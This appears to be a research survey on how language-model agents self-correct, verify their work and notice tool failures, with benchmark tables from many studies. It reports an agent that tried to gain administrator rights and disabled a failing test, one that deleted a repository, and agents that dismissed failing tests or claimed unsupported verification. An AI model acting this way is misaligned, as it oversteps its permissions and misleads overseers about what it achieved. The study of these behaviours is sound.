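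Three methods from 2023 set the patterns for later work. In each, a model produces an output, receives criticism and tries again. The methods differ in what information the criticism is based on.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model for everything. It writes a first answer y₀ to the input x, comments on the answer, and rewrites it:

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

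Here *M* is the model, fb_t is its feedback on version *t*, and the two *p*'s are prompts with a few worked examples of feedback and revision. The prompts are the same for every input of a given type, so the loop adds no information about the particular case.

GPT-4's own feedback was enough to improve the style of its writing. In a dialogue task, judges preferred its refined replies 74.6% of the time, against 25.4% for its first drafts. But on school maths problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, maths scores rose by more than 5 points.

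*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) has the model test its answer with a tool. For a factual question, the model writes a search query and receives up to 400 characters from the top web page. If the model solved a maths problem by writing a program, an interpreter runs the program and returns the output. The model then uses the web text or program output to write its critique.

On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 62.1 to 69.8 when it could search for evidence. When it had to make up the evidence instead, it reached only 64.4. Tools mattered less in maths, where the average gain was 7.0 points with an interpreter and 5.5 without. An interpreter can show that a program runs, but the program may still answer the wrong question.

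Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, rely on a signal about a whole attempt. An evaluator scores the attempt, a language model writes a note about what went wrong, and the agent starts again from the beginning with the note in its prompt. The signal depends on the task:

- In ALFWorld, the household text game, the environment signals when the task is complete. A simple rule also ends an attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same reply, or takes more than 30 actions.
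- On HotpotQA, software compares the agent's answer with the correct one and reports whether they match.
- In programming, the model writes its own tests, and running them provides the signal.

With GPT-3, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over a series of attempts. In failed runs without Reflexion, the agent often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. A check after the pick-up would have caught this error immediately. Reflexion deals with it only after the attempt has failed, and then needs to reset the world, which is possible in a game but not in a customer's inbox.

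The HotpotQA result has a different weakness. The signal comes from an answer key, and a user who had the key would not need the agent.

### What happens without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much self-correction depends on an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, software stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

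| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The GPT-4 scores come from only 100 or 200 questions each, so the smaller drops may be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's large drop on common-sense questions is not. Those questions are multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and asking the model to find problems with its answer seems to push it towards another option.

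A little algebra shows why reviewing is risky for a good model. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The review therefore helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). GPT-4 scored 95.5% in maths, so its fixing rate must be more than 21 times its spoiling rate. The untuned robot detector that did harm in undisturbed runs had the same problem. With the answer key, *b* is zero, so the score cannot fall.

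Huang and colleagues also criticised how earlier work had measured its gains. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text that included up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt described this task more fully than the first prompt did. With a better first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine lowered that to 75.1%. Another method had several copies of a model debate their answers. On school maths, debate scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

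### Why models correct other people's errors more readily

All the models in those experiments are now far behind the best, and later studies disagree about how well the result holds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from both rereading and outside resources, with steadier gains from outside resources. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It attributes this to a stronger model's remaining errors being "deeper". That is plausible, since easy mistakes should disappear first as models improve, but it also means the models were correcting different sets of errors.

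Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, removed that difference by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the model's own unfinished answer says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the error. The "blind spot" is the share of its accuracy that the model loses when the error appears to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with own error) / (accuracy with user's error)

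Fourteen open models without training in extended reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own text that they could correct elsewhere. This blind spot averaged 64.5%.

The blind spot seems to come largely from training. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Two sets generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B, for instance, reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without the word and 79.3% with it. In its reasoning mode, it was right 89.4% of the time without the added word.

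Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot. The 2023 results therefore probably overstate the problem for today's leading models, which usually reason before they answer. Developers can also directly train models to correct themselves, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Planted errors may be easier to correct than real ones, though. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Even outside help may not be enough for some smaller models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models could find and fix their reasoning errors when given the correct answer, and found that, past a certain point, longer reasoning was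 associated with lower accuracy.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, brought the question closer to agents, whose context mixes their own thoughts with tool replies and stored notes. They put a false claim in an agent's thoughts and asked it to audit its work. They then repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's reply or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim in maths problems:

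| Model | Own thought only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and the gains for gpt-oss-20B are not statistically significant. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

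The conditions differed in more than the message's label. In the first condition the claim appears once, deep in the agent's thoughts, and in the others it appears again on its own. A follow-up with Qwen2.5-72B found that setting the claim apart without a new label produced part of the effect, and adding the label increased it. The scores also count only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the relabelling did more to make models point out errors than to improve their final answers.

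A harness could use this effect by giving an agent's work to a second model and presenting it as someone else's. This may bring out knowledge the first model failed to use, but neither model will learn from it whether a file exists.

### Agreement bias

Models can also misjudge other agents' work. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave models that can read images the task, screenshots and actions from about 1,300 complete runs by agents on websites and desktop computers, and asked them to judge each run. The models accepted most of the successful runs, but they also accepted many failed ones, a tendency the team calls *agreement bias*.

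In one failed run, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It put a suitable item in the basket without comparing prices and stopped before the checkout. Ordinary judges approved the run and wrote reasons to justify it. A confident closing message from the agent can also mislead a judge, but these judges did not receive the agent's commentary.

This need not conflict with the finding that models readily correct other people's errors, because the two tasks differ. A false sum appears in the text, so a model can contradict it directly. In the shopping run, every action looks sensible and the error is a missing step, which a judge will notice only if it has some idea of what the run should have contained.

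Several obvious remedies for the bias towards approval failed. Taking a majority vote over eight verdicts barely changed the results, because each verdict had the same bias. The bias was worse when the judge could choose only success or failure than when it could also choose "partial success". Judges from a different model family than the agent's were biased too. The bias grew when the judge was weaker than the agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 28% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

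### Writing the criteria before seeing the run

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, makes the model set its standard first:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task.
2. In a separate call, it receives the full run together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

The table combines the website and desktop runs:

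| Judge | Failures caught, ordinary | Failures caught, criteria first | Successes accepted, ordinary | Successes accepted, criteria first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |

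GPT-5 had the least room to improve, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the bias may now be smaller. The bias also isn't universal, since GPT-5.2 was too strict when it judged phone agents.

The description and the verdict need to come from separate calls. On the website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures as an ordinary judge, 49% when it wrote the description and the verdict in one response, and 71% when it wrote the description first in a separate call. When the model can already see the run, it tends to write criteria that the run meets.

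The description adds no evidence about the run, only general knowledge that the model already had but did not apply. Giving the ordinary judge a web search tool instead did not help, presumably because a search can find information on how people shop online but not on what this agent put in its basket.

Even with the criteria written first, about 28% of the runs the judge approved were failures, down from about 40% with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash judge. The website agent succeeded in 47% of all its runs. The method also rejected more successful runs, partly because it was stricter than the benchmark. For example, if an agent bought the first search result and it happened to be the cheapest, the benchmark counted a success, but the judge rejected the run because the agent had not compared prices.

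Andrade and colleagues then passed the judge's objections to the agent during the run. When the website agent received them each time it tried to stop, its success rate rose from 45% to 54%, compared with 46% with an ordinary judge. The agent used 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as without a judge. On a simulated robot task, hanging a tool on a stand, success fell from 24% to 16% with an ordinary judge and rose to 32% with the new one, though over only 50 attempts.

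They also put the judge into a Reflexion loop, where the agent reflects on each attempt and tries again. With the benchmark's own verdicts as the signal, success on the website tasks rose by up to 21 points after three rounds. It hardly rose with an ordinary judge, but rose by up to 10 points with a judge that used criteria written beforehand. A model can therefore replace part of the outside signal that Reflexion depends on, in this case about half.

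### Every five steps or only at the end

A judge that waits until the agent stops may be too late to prevent damage, such as a deleted file. Andrade and colleagues therefore compared a single check at that point with a check every five steps:

| Judge and timing | Desktop tasks completed | Website tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No judge | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary, at the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
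| Ordinary, every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Criteria first, at the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Criteria first, every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

More frequent checks added 0.8 to 1.6 points. A better judge mattered far more than better timing on the websites and about as much on the desktop, where the effect of timing varied by program. When the criteria were written first, frequent checks raised success from 36% to 47% in the Thunderbird email program but lowered it from 35% to 29% in the Impress presentation program. These figures are averages over three runs, so some of the variation may be noise.

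### Choosing the best of several runs

A model can also be a useful judge if it only has to compare runs. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, have an agent attempt the same task several times, and a second model picks the best attempt. Ordinary judges are bad at this because they write a single whole number as a score, and two long runs often get the same one. Kwok and colleagues instead read the probability that the model gives to every possible score, and take the average:

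R(x, τ) = (1/CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

Here *x* is the task and *τ* is the run. The inner sum weights the value φ of each of 20 possible scores *v_g* by that score's probability *p*. The outer sums average the result over *K* repetitions and *C* criteria. For coding, the three criteria are whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs contained no signs of failure.

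One task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, the agent never made this comparison on the real database. An ordinary judge scored the two runs equally in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the successful run in the other 12. The averaged score favored the successful run in 77 trials and the failed run in 23. This is an improvement, since breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, but the averaged score also replaced many harmless ties with errors.

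| Benchmark | Average single run | Run chosen by the model | Perfect choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge's choice recovered 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On Terminal-Bench, this meant solving about three more of the 89 tasks, but it took five runs per task. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was much weaker than GPT-5.5, whose runs it compared, so comparing runs may be easier than deciding whether a single run succeeded. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than both.

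This method is for tasks that an agent can attempt several times in separate copies of the environment. It doesn't help an agent that has just sent a payment and needs to know whether the payment arrived. The chosen run may also have failed, since all the runs may have failed.

### What rereading can replace

In the belief formula for partially observable environments, only a new observation corrects the prediction. An agent that had made perfect use of its earlier observations would gain nothing from reading them again. Language models fall well short of that, so rereading can help them find a slip in a calculation, a requirement that the draft ignores, or a tool reply that they overlooked. For example, the ALFWorld agent that acted as if a pepper shaker were in the sink already had evidence against this in its context.

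A model that rereads its record cannot recover information that was never recorded. If the harness in the Gemini CLI case dropped the error message from `mkdir`, a second model reading the same record would have had no more reason than the first to doubt that the folder existed.

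## Do agents check their work when nobody tells them to?

If rereading cannot replace new evidence, it matters whether agents collect that evidence without being told to. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 measured this in coding agents, which can check their work by running it. The results seem to conflict unless we separate three questions: whether an agent checks at all, whether the check is relevant to the task, and whether the agent acts on the result.

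### How often agents run a check

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven coding models checked their file edits on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Depending on the model, agents ran a recognised checking command in the same turn or before the next edit for only 7% to 17% of the turns in which they edited a file.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, report almost the opposite on the same benchmark. They used language models to mark the point in each run where the agent, one of ten tested, first had a complete solution, correct or not. The agents ran at least one relevant check after that point in 99.5% of runs, and every agent did so in at least 98% of its own runs.

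Both figures can be true because one counts edits and the other counts runs. An agent that makes ten edits in each run and tests only after the last one has checked after 10% of its edits and in 100% of its runs. These agents most likely make their edits first and check them late in the run, which is often good enough for code in a sandbox.

A count of recognised commands can miss an agent that tests its work with an improvised script, and it doesn't show whether a test was relevant. A model that reads the whole run can recognise unusual checks, but it may count too many actions as checks. The harness may also affect the results, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and all ten of their agents used the same one.

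### Looking at the running program after the last edit

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The benchmark consists of 105 software repairs in which agents can edit code and also operate the program through screenshots, clicks and keys. Reviewers read 116 runs in which an agent had both kinds of access and changed the code. They recorded a final check only if, after the last substantial edit, the agent had the new version running, used the affected feature and received a screenshot of the result.

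| Type of software | Checked after last edit | Did not | Unclear | Success if checked | Success if not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web | 24 | 7 | 1 | 46% | 6% |
| Games | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17% | 13% |
| Server operations | 23 | 9 | 0 | 68% | 6% |
| Mobile | 10 | 11 | 0 | 84% | 11% |

The agents made this check in 64 of the 116 runs. The reviewers chose fixed numbers of successes and failures for each model, so this share doesn't estimate how often agents make the check in general. The success rates correct for this choice.

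In 19 runs on mobile tasks, agents looked at the program after at least one edit, but in nine of those runs they did not look again after the last edit.

The success rates do not show that looking caused the repairs to succeed. An agent may run out of time on a hard task before it has anything worth looking at, while an easy task leaves time for a final look. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe the differences only as associations. Their definition also excludes command-line tests, so an agent in the "did not" column may have checked its code that way.

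### What happens when the harness sends a reminder

If agents simply forget to check, a reminder should help. In one version of their experiment, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the harness send a reminder after each edit, up to four times per run. The reminder told the agent to run what it had changed as a user would and to read the actual output. It also said that rereading the code was not evidence, and that the agent should say "unverified" if it could not run the code.

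The table shows the results when the reminder arrived as an ordinary user message. SWE-bench Verified is the set of real software problems. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Edits with a check, no reminders | Reminders followed by a check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10% | 67% | +14.3 | −4.6 |
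| Qwen3.8-Max | 17% | 60% | +13.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 12% | 72% | +4.8 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10% | 69% | +3.6 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13% | 61% | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 7% | 62% | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 58% | −3.6 | +5.7 |

The reminders probably made the agents check more, but we can't tell how much more by comparing the first two columns, because the first counts checks up to the next edit and the second counts checks within two turns of a reminder. Agents ran a command within two turns of at least 90% of the reminders, so in many cases they ran something that did not count as a check.

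More checking raised success only modestly. The average success rate rose by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and fell by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. When the same reminder came as a system message marked as automated, the gains were 3.5 and 3.6 points. A single instruction in the system prompt, given before the work began, did about as well, with gains of 3.3 and 3.9.

The models that checked most often after a reminder did not improve the most. GLM-5.2 followed more reminders with a check than any other model, but Qwen3.8-Max gained far more on Terminal-Bench. Each Terminal-Bench figure comes from about 30 tasks, with three attempts at each, so a change of a few points could be chance. All seven models are also less capable than the best models of late 2026.

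Extra checking can do damage. In one run where it was told to test its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted the hook that deployed the website. It rebuilt the repository but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. A read-only check would have avoided this.

### Whether the check is relevant

Some reminders led to checks that tested the wrong thing. In a typesetting task, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled but overlooked invalid word substitutions in the text. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query faster. It confirmed that the new query returned the same output but missed the running-time requirement.

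A third task was to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. Without any added verification, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote 39 tests and its pattern passed them all, but it failed the task because the pattern only worked when the address came before the date. In another run, a separate model reviewed the work and tried a line with the date first, which the pattern missed. MiniMax-M2.5 used this example to fix the pattern and passed the task.

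The reviewer in that run was Qwen3.7-Plus, which started with no memory of the agent's work and ran its own tests. Four versions of this review raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Even the weakest version beat the best reminder on each benchmark. This suggests that irrelevant checks were a bigger problem than forgetting to check, though the reviewer also pointed out a specific fault for the agent to fix, which a reminder cannot do.

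*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured relevance on a larger scale, using 73 software features that developers originally built in several stages. An agent receives the specification for one stage, implements it, and then receives the next, building on its own earlier code. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never learns the results. Three language models labelled what the agents had checked. A researcher labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with 89% to 97% of the labels about checking.

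In 68% of the stages, the agents' checks covered every requirement in the specification. Those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 55% of the time, compared with 42% when the checks covered only some requirements. The gap was nearly the same among agents working on the same stage of the same task, so easier tasks do not explain it.

Agents sometimes failed the hidden tests even when their own checks covered every requirement. This happened in 239 stages where the agent had either just started or passed the previous stage, and its last test had passed. In 54% of these cases, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong, and in another 24% it had missed a case or left part of the work undone. Unfair hidden tests probably don't explain these failures. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated the first unmet expectation outright in 34, and it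 followed from the specifications or the existing code in the other 26.

These are real examples of the hard case in which an agent's code and its test share a mistake. *CUA-SWE* reports another. GPT-6 Astra had to reproduce a work schedule from a drawing, and it misread two links between jobs and one delay. Its tests contained the same misreadings, so they passed.

### How much a passing self-written test is worth

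To find out how often a self-check gives the right verdict, Luo and colleagues replayed each run in a fresh environment up to the agent's first complete solution, and graded that solution with the benchmark's official tests. They then compared the grade with the verdict of the agent's own checks:

- When the solution was wrong, the checks exposed an error 61% of the time.
- When it was right, they found no error 90% of the time.
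- When the checks reported an error, the solution really was wrong 93% of the time.
- When they found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

The last figure depends heavily on how good the first solutions were. If *a* is the share of first solutions that are right, Bayes' rule gives approximately

P(right | no error found) = 0.90a / (0.90a + 0.39(1 − a))

A result of 52% implies that *a*, the share of first solutions that were correct, was only about 31%. A clean check therefore raised the chance that a solution was correct from about 31% to 52%. If *a* had been 80%, a solution with a clean check would have had about a 90% chance of being correct.

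The self-written tests in *FEATUREARC* were much less informative. The table compares how often each agent passed the hidden tests for new behaviour overall and when its own last test had passed:

| Agent | Stages ending on a passing self-test | Hidden tests passed, all stages | Hidden tests passed after a passing self-test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 78% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
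| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 70% | 50.6% | 57.1% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 66% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 78% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 68% | 43.0% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 40.3% | 41.5% |
| All | 74% | 50.4% | 52.7% |

For most of the agents, a passing test barely changed the odds that the stage was solved. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended almost every stage with a passing test and still failed half of the hidden tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which probably solve more stages, but solving more stages would not by itself make their tests more informative.

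The two studies' results may differ because they examined checks made at different times. Luo and colleagues judged the checks of a first solution, before any repairs, while Wang, Wu and colleagues looked at the last test of a stage. By then an agent has usually fixed the errors its tests could detect, so most of the remaining errors are ones the tests miss.

A passing self-test barely predicted whether a stage would pass the hidden tests. After a successful stage, agents passed 70.2% of all stages and 71.3% of those that ended on a passing self-test. After a failed stage, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. The pass rate was lower after a failure because the code already contained an error from the stage before, not because the agents' tests had got worse.

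Agents seldom looked for such errors. Nobody had asked them to recheck earlier stages, and their own tests rarely covered them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them.

### Whether the agent acts on the result

A relevant check is useful only if the agent responds to it. In Luo and colleagues' study, when a check correctly exposed an error, agents ended up with a correct solution 49% of the time on average, ranging from 24% for the worst agent to 76% for the best. Repairs were still a large part of the agents' success, because the share of tasks solved rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last.

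The study also reports a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final score. Some of that correlation is built in, because every successful repair is also a solved task. A more capable model is also likely to do better on both measures.

Agents can also dismiss a failing test without checking its cause. In *FEATUREARC*, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent declared that the failure was unrelated to its work or already present. Agents could easily have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. They were sometimes right to carry on, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests, but without the comparison they could not know which failures were safe to ignore.

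Training can improve what a model does after it reaches a first solution. Luo and colleagues let a small Qwen3.5 model work until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over, with instructions to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. They kept the successful runs and trained the small model only on the stronger model's part. Across three sizes of model, the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model gave results 4 to 9 points lower than this method, probably because a model has to learn to find and fix the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The experiment taught checking and repair together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

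### When the agent cannot check

Sometimes an agent cannot check its work, and the honest response is to say so. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed faults in the environments of otherwise solvable repair tasks and recorded 19,371 runs by eight model configurations. In three of the twelve conditions the agent could still edit the code but could not test it, because the test files were unreadable, the Python installation was damaged, or the sandbox disappeared after an edit. The right response was to save the repair and finish with a field named "verified" set to false.

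The study scores a claim of verification against the record. One rule checks how the agent ended the run and what it entered in the "verified" field. Another checks whether the final report names the fault and cites output that the agent actually received. These rules can catch an agent that claims a success its run does not support, but a report can satisfy both and still leave out what the agent tested. A language model also judged the agents' requests for human help. It rated almost all of them as naming the obstacle, but 35.7% as only partly describing the agent's progress and what it had verified, so the next person might have to repeat the checks.

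The other faults tested whether agents act on what they have learned. Six conditions, such as read-only source files, made the task impossible without outside help. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to know this, but in about a third it carried on until it reached a limit on the run, usually 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step five but kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

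Giving agents a tool to ask a person for help cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. This effect was much larger than the reminders' effect on success, perhaps because these agents already had the right evidence and lacked only an acceptable way to stop. The tool helped Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot but did almost nothing for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. Newer models now outperform all three.

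### Three models on the same bug

One web task in *CUA-SWE* illustrates these differences. The agent had to fix faulty object resizing in a drawing program without breaking the way users select objects inside a frame. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all fixed the resizing.

GPT-6 Astra then dragged the object past the edge of its frame and found that the program no longer selected it. It changed the code that decides which object a click lands on, repeated the drag and submitted a repair that passed. GPT-5.6 Sol had experimented with the same code but undid its changes before submitting. Claude Opus 5 did not repair that code. In both their versions, a user who clicked the part of the object outside the frame lost the selection.

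All three agents had the same tools, so any of them could have tried the same drag. GPT-6 Astra's extra check was relevant because it tested what a user would do next, and the agent acted on what it saw. Each model made only one attempt at this one task, which is too little evidence to rank their checking habits. Across the 36 web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 67%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 58% and Claude Opus 5 on 56%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

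## Do agents notice when an action or a tool has failed?

An agent that runs no checks of its own may still discover a failure, because the tool's output often contains a sign of it. To measure how often agents notice these signs, researchers need to know exactly when a tool failed, so they cause the failures themselves.

### Breaking a tool on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking one part of a system at a known point and recording how the rest responds. Engineers used it on ordinary software long before language models existed. With agents, the broken part is usually a tool's reply. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do it as follows:

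1. The agent carries out a task with working tools while software records every reply.
2. The agent starts the same task again. The software plays back the recorded replies but alters one of them.
3. If the agent then makes a call that it did not make the first time, the call goes to the real tool.
4. The software compares the two runs and marks the point where they diverge.

The altered reply can contain a *loud failure*, which produces an explicit error message, or a quiet one, which doesn't. In one quiet case, the user asked for India's most recent population figure. The software replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion, and left the year in the reply. Three of the five agents presented the old count as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure.

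The same pattern held across 120 scenarios. Four of the five agents passed at least 39 of the 40 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and refused permissions, but none passed more than 29 of the 40 with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. With automatic retries, the weakest agent, which used a Llama model, passed all 10 timeout scenarios instead of 3. Retries barely helped with stale data, because querying an outdated source again usually returns the same outdated answer.

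### Over-trust in quiet errors

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Tools Fail*, that models accept quiet errors too readily. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The output had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and produce a justification for it, and most did far worse with the broken calculator than with none. They rejected a wrong answer more often when more of its characters differed from the right one, but the numerical size of the error mattered much less.

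ToolMaze, the benchmark that Panthi and Abdelfattah used for their monitors, tests whether agents recover. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built its 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. A fault can be loud or quiet. It can also be temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent, so that the agent has to find another route or stop. The table shows how often nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose a valid way to recover when their prompt warned them that tools might fail:

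| | Loud fault | Quiet fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

On average, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the fault was quiet. Many of these faults were fairly obvious, including physically impossible values, unrelated replies and missing fields.

Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in completing tasks without faults, but only about 5 points in recovery. However, six models from several developers are weak evidence for a trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also since released stronger models than the three named here.

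### How often agents treat a failed call as a problem

An agent that fails to recover may have missed the fault, or it may have noticed and found no way around it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these two cases separately in 1,920 runs. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking site. The models were three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The newest dates from 2025, and all six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

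In each run, either the tools worked normally or a single fault occurred. Three types of fault were loud: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a parameter's name. In the quiet condition, the call worked but the software altered the reply, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another model, which was not told which runs contained faults, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

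| What the tool did | Runs | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worked normally | 306 | 26.8% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timed out | 379 | 91.6% |
| Was no longer available | 273 | 91.2% |
| Rejected a parameter's name | 284 | 91.2% |

The combined rate for the loud failures is 91.3%. The three rates are almost identical even though each fault calls for a different response, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself.

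The first row matters for interpreting the second. Agents reported problems in over a quarter of the runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the reports after a wrong value probably had nothing to do with that value. If *f* is the rate of such unrelated reports and *h* is the rate after a fault, the share of faults that agents really noticed is roughly

d = (h − f) / (1 − f)

This gives 44% for quiet failures and 88% for loud ones, if unrelated reports are equally common in both kinds of run. The estimate is rough because, with only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the quiet rate is 46% to 71%. The judge also agreed with a human coder on only 86% of the runs both labelled.

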